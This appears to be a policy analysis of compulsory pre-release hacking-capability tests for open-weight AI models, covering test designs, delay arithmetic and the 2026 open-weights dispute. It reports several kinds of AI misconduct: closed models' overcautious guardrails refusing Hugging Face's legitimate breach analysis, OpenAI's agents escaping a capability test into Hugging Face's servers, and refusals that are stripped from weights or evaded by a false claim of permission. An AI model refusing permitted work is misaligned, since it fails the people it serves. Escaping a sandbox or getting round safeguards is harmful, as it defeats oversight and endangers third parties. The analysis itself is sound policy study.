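In December 2026, no American or European rule clearly required testing gpt-oss or GLM-5.3 for hacking skill before publishing the weights. A stricter law could require such a test for every capable model. How much harm the test prevented would depend on which version of the model testers examined and whether a bad result could stop the release.

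### Four ways to design the test

A law could require developers to show that the finished model refuses harmful requests. This would catch careless safety training. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 readily attempted exploits when testers stated no malicious purpose. CBS News reports that the AI security company Mindgard took a week to get another Moonshot model, Kimi 2.6, to produce dangerous information about cyberattacks and weapons, without changing its weights.

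A refusal test would not detect changes people make to a model after downloading it. GLM-5.3 might well have passed, since it refused most openly harmful requests, but removing those refusals required few resources. A strict refusal requirement could also do some harm, because developers might meet it by making their models refuse legitimate security work more often. Overcautious guardrails had already kept Hugging Face from using closed models to analyse a break-in to its own systems.

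A capability test measures how well a model can hack. The testers need a version that does not refuse hacking requests, and they have to choose the right task. On the published results, a law barring the release of any open-weight model that could build a complete exploit in ExploitBench would have allowed GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 and blocked GLM-5.3. If the law had instead barred any model that could get through The Last Ones, the simulated company network, it would have blocked Kimi K3 as well.

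A test that counts only completed attacks can miss a good deal of useful skill. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 solved none of the multi-stage challenges in CyScenarioBench, but often surveyed the target or completed an early stage of the break-in before it stalled. A skilled attacker could take over from there. Saxe argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, and that private AI agents could transform it by helping with many tasks at once. A test of one task would underestimate that kind of help.

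In the third design, testers remove the model's refusals and retrain it to hack before measuring its capabilities. This comes closest to what an attacker could do with the weights. The UK AI Security Institute ranks audits with full access to the model and careful selection of training data as the two most important techniques for managing open-weight risks. A developer might normally hesitate to give outsiders its weights, but it has little reason to if it is about to publish them.

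The result of a test still depends on the testers' skill and budget. OpenAI retrained gpt-oss and barely improved its hacking, while Z.ai used much broader training to turn the base model behind GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3. A regulator with a small budget could easily conclude that a model had little room to improve.

These tests can stop a release only if someone has the power to act on the results, as the case of Kimi K3 suggests. A fourth design would therefore let officials delay or forbid a release. They would have to decide how much danger is too much, because a test score cannot determine that. A poor test could also lead them to the wrong decision. For example, a regulator that relied on refusal rates could have approved GLM-5.3.

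### What a compulsory test would have changed

The table shows what testing a modified version of the model could prevent in the main cases, and what a power to stop the release would add. It assumes that the law covers the developer, which for Moonshot and Z.ai would require China's cooperation.

| Case | What the test would have added | What a power to stop release would have changed |
|---|---|---|
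| gpt-oss | Little, since OpenAI had already tested a retrained version | Probably nothing, because the model's hacking skill was low |
| Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 | Scores for versions without refusals | Probably nothing, given how poorly models of that time handled long attacks |
| Models trained on CyberLLMInstruct | Nothing, unless the law covered people who fine-tune models | Nothing about the original releases |
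| Altered copies of Llama and Gemma | A warning that people could easily remove the refusals | Only withholding the originals would have prevented the copies |
| GLM-5.2 | Results before the release instead of weeks after it | Possibly a delay, depending on the threshold |
| Kimi K3 | Fuller results, since the institutes could test only the hosted version | Possibly a delay |
| GLM-5.3 | Independent results before the release | Probably a delay, if the threshold concerned building exploits |
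| Hugging Face breach | Nothing | Nothing, because the models broke in during OpenAI's own testing |

The test would have mattered most for the three Chinese models, which are also the hardest for an American or European law to reach.

Stopping GLM-5.2's release would also have deprived defenders of a useful tool. Z.ai published the model on 16 June, and Hugging Face used it in July to decipher the attackers' code. A two-month delay would have forced Hugging Face to find another capable model that it could run on its own computers.

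Testing what a model can do in an attack can itself lead to a breach. Testers have to give the model tools and let it try, and OpenAI's agents got out of such a test and into Hugging Face's servers. A law that required more of these tests would also need rules on where and how to run them.

### How much time a delay buys

Suppose a regulator stops one developer from publishing a model, and a rival outside the law publishes a similar one d months later. Attackers who wanted such a model then have to wait d months longer for it, so the rule has bought defenders d months. If the regulator can hold the model back for only h months, the gain is the smaller of the two:

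months gained = min(h, d)

A 60-day review would gain two months at most, even if the rival needed four months to release a similar model. If a similar model is already public, the rule gains nothing.

This assumes that the rival's timetable does not depend on the stopped release, that the two models are equally useful to attackers, and that nobody steals or leaks the first one. Defenders also need access to a comparable model in the meantime, or they would face the same unpatched flaws d months later.

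Whether the time is enough depends on how quickly people find flaws, repair them and install the repairs. Assume that defenders need one month to find a given flaw with the model's help. Assume that the repair takes two and a half months, roughly the time between Calif's first PHP2Shell exploits and the public fix, and that half of the machines still vulnerable are updated each month after that. Then, for delays longer than 3.5 months:

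share of machines protected = 1 − 0.5^(d − 3.5)

| Delay | Comparable gap | Machines protected when the rival's model comes out | What defenders would have to do in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Kimi K3 to GLM-5.3 | None | Install existing fixes and cut off exposed systems |
| 4 months | The shorter lag estimated for open models | 29% | Find flaws in the first few weeks and repair them quickly |
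| 7 months | The longer lag estimated for open models | 91% | Keep owners installing updates for months |

Events in 2026 came close to the one-month case. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights by 27 July, and those of the more capable GLM-5.3 followed around the end of August, so a ban on Kimi K3 alone would have gained about a month. On these assumptions, a month is too short to repair newly discovered flaws but long enough to update half of the machines that still lack an existing fix. Such machines are a serious concern, and Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, expected attacks on known but unpatched flaws to increase in the months after Mythos Preview's announcement.

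If a regulator stopped a leading American developer from publishing its best model, this could plausibly delay public access to similar capabilities by about four months. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems. UK AISI's estimate of the lag extends to seven months. Both figures describe past models, and a sudden advance by a rival could make the next gap much shorter.

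The difference between 29 and 91 per cent comes from three more months of delay, so the value of a delay stays close to zero until the repairs are ready and then climbs quickly. The exact percentages depend on invented rates, and the real pace varies widely, as the PHP and Plex updates showed.

Even if 91 per cent of a million machines are protected, 90,000 remain vulnerable. These could become easier to attack than before, because a published fix can reveal the flaw, as Epoch AI's tests on Firefox showed.

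### What no single test can settle

Accurate test results can become outdated quickly. CAISI and Irregular independently placed GLM-5.2's hacking skill in a similar range to that of Claude Opus 4.6, but about two months after GLM-5.2's release, Z.ai launched the much stronger GLM-5.3 on the same base model. A law could require a new test after substantial retraining, but it would not catch anyone who retrained the weights in private.

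Better harnesses can raise a model's capability without retraining. A regulator could order repeat tests as harnesses improve, and the developer of a closed model could respond to worrying results by tightening its filters or withdrawing the model. If the weights have already been published, those results could only serve as a warning.

A release test also cannot affect copies that are already public. Hugging Face listed more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", according to CBS News. Blocking a new model does little if one of these can already do the same work.

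Developers in other countries pose a similar problem. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) reported in August that the White House was preparing to bring open-weight models into its voluntary testing. A company in Beijing could decline to take part. A compulsory American test would put more pressure on companies that want to sell to American customers, but criminals can download a model from any country.

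The test itself can also be wrong, in either direction. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate was 10 per cent, the chance that all ten attempts would fail was

0.9^10 = about 35 per cent

So the testers could easily have reported that the model had never completed the attack. At that rate, they would need 29 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success. A full run with GLM-5.2 cost about $46, so 29 would cost only roughly $1,300.

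Memorised code can make a model look more skilled than it is, a problem Pogorelec describes in Irregular's tests of GLM-5.3. A regulator that relied on such a test might block a model that mostly reproduces memorised public software. Testing on private or newly written code would reduce this error, but testers would have to keep replacing the tasks as they became public.

### The argument over open weights

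The public dispute in July 2026 was mostly about prohibition. After reports that American officials might ban US companies from using Chinese open-weight models, technology companies published an open letter defending open weights. The letter had 25 signatories on 24 July, its first day (Lichtenberg, Fortune, 2026). Google and OpenAI signed that weekend (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). Anthropic did not sign, but the total had reached more than 270 by 3 August.

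The letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026) admits that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that developers lose control of them, and that altered versions are hard to trace. Its main security argument is that defenders need models as good as their attackers'. It adds that closed models can also be breached or misused, and may fail in ways outsiders cannot see. If everyone depends on a few providers, a failure at one affects many users at once. Open models let many more people look for weaknesses and develop safeguards.

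Attackers have repeatedly misused closed models, which supports part of this. The argument about developing safeguards is weaker, because researchers have had open models to work on for years and the defences they built into the weights have mostly failed against tampering.

Anthropic answered in a post by Dario Amodei, who denied that he had ever wanted a ban on open-weight models. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not reduce misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones committing crimes with them. He wanted mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. The tests would show whether open weights add risk, so nobody would have to decide that in advance.

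This is a strong case for testing, but the post doesn't explain what should happen to a model that does badly. If nobody has the power to block its release, the result could be another Kimi K3, but using that power could amount to a ban on publishing the most capable weights. Amodei also wrote that testing would have to be global to be effective, so the Chinese government would have to agree. He thought this was possible because China has its own interest in preventing AI-made biological weapons. Agreement on hacking may be harder to reach because governments use it for espionage.

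Someone could sign the letter and still accept compulsory tests. The letter opposes prohibition and "premature restrictions" but endorses rigorous evaluation and red-teaming. Its call for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" is harder to reconcile with its own account of the risk, because many people may already have copies of an open-weight model by the time it has demonstrably caused harm.

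SaferAI's Henry Papadatos takes a stricter position. He told TechCrunch, in remarks carried by The Next Web, that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital needs far longer to replace its systems or retrain its staff, so giving both the same model would help the gang more. The slow updates to Plex servers fit this argument, but it is less convincing for software that one company can fix and update automatically on most machines.

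Clem Delangue of Hugging Face argues on behalf of defenders, and his company's experience is the best evidence for his position. Closed models' safeguards blocked Hugging Face's legitimate security work, while the hacker in the OALABS case usually got past refusals by claiming to have permission. Restrictions could leave defenders worse off if they comply while attackers can evade them.

That argument supports giving defenders a capable model with few refusals, but they don't necessarily need public weights for that. In June OpenAI made GPT-5.5-Cyber, its model for security work, more permissive and more capable, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Vetted access of this kind would suit a large security team, but it would be less useful to an unvetted small company or one that cannot send its data to a provider.

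Both sides of the dispute have commercial interests. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that companies selling closed models stand to gain from greater scrutiny of open ones. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and other critics warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competitors. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible, but it makes a similar point about restrictions on access and doubts that they would stop sophisticated attackers. Many of the letter's signatories sell chips, computing power or services that people use to run open models.

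These interests are a good reason to have someone other than a competitor run the tests and set the threshold, but they do not show who is right. Amodei's proposed exemption would spare small developers some of the cost, though a start-up that built a highly capable model would still have to pay it.

In November the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic renewed their calls for tighter rules, pointing to their own decisions to pause the testing and release of models that fell short of safety standards (Grande, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*). These pauses show that a company can stop voluntarily, but they do not bind its competitors.

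Some sceptics doubt that restricting models is worth the effort. Axios pointed out in June that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without models like Mythos. An article in Lawfare describes keeping dangerous models from bad actors as an unwinnable battle and recommends that governments concentrate on securing their systems. That may be right over several years, but restrictions could still cause a delay of a few months, which can be worthwhile if defenders use the time.

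### Alternatives to a release test

In a staged release, the developer first offers the model through its own service and publishes the weights later. The UK AI Security Institute recommends monitoring use at each stage before the full release. Kimi K3's hosted stage was due to last 11 days and GLM-5.3's about two weeks. Both were probably too short to reveal much misuse, given that Anthropic took about two months to investigate and report on the 2025 espionage campaign. A longer stage would help only if the developer or a regulator was prepared to cancel the release of the weights.

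Defenders can use such a stage to find flaws before attackers get the same model. Anthropic did this on a large scale with Project Glasswing, which it announced together with Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It withheld Mythos Preview from general release and gave it to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3's weights came out nearly five months after the announcement, which would be long enough for many repairs under the assumptions above.

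Glasswing is the best example of defenders using a delay, although the figure of 10,000 flaws found comes from Anthropic. Fasano and colleagues use it as evidence of a head start, but the protection depends on how many of those flaws people had repaired by the end of August. Organisations outside the project benefited only indirectly, through updates to software they used.

A developer that plans to publish its weights could run a similar project first. Z.ai did so on a smaller scale with its security partners, but two weeks was probably too short for the affected software projects to repair many of the flaws that Z.ai and its partners had found. Z.ai could have tied the release date to the progress of those repairs instead of setting it in advance.

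Legal duties on hosting sites could slow a model's spread after release. The UK AI Security Institute notes that stopping downloads helps even though nobody can recall existing copies, and that developers can offer a safer replacement. It also describes ways to trace a model's origins, and thinks the main obstacle is getting hosting sites to adopt them. A law could require large sites to trace the origins of new uploads, restrict altered versions of the most capable models and respond to reports within a fixed time.

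Such duties would have some effect because a few accounts supply so many of the compressed copies. They would do little to stop private sharing or sites in countries without the rule. They could also restrict copies that researchers need, unless the sites let researchers apply for access.

Faster patching helps regardless of which model an attacker uses or where its developer is based. In the earlier example, cutting the repair time from two and a half months to one would raise the share of machines protected after four months from 29 to 75 per cent. Lengthening the delay by a month and a half would have the same effect, but a regulator would have to hold back every comparable model for that time.

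AI can speed up some of the work of finding and fixing software flaws. Cisco, for instance, has released Antares, a set of open-weight models that look for vulnerabilities in code. But someone still has to check each report, write a repair that doesn't break anything else and get people to install it. Much of the affected software belongs to small projects with few staff. Faster patching also does nothing against phishing or scams, which exploit people's trust and often need no software flaw.
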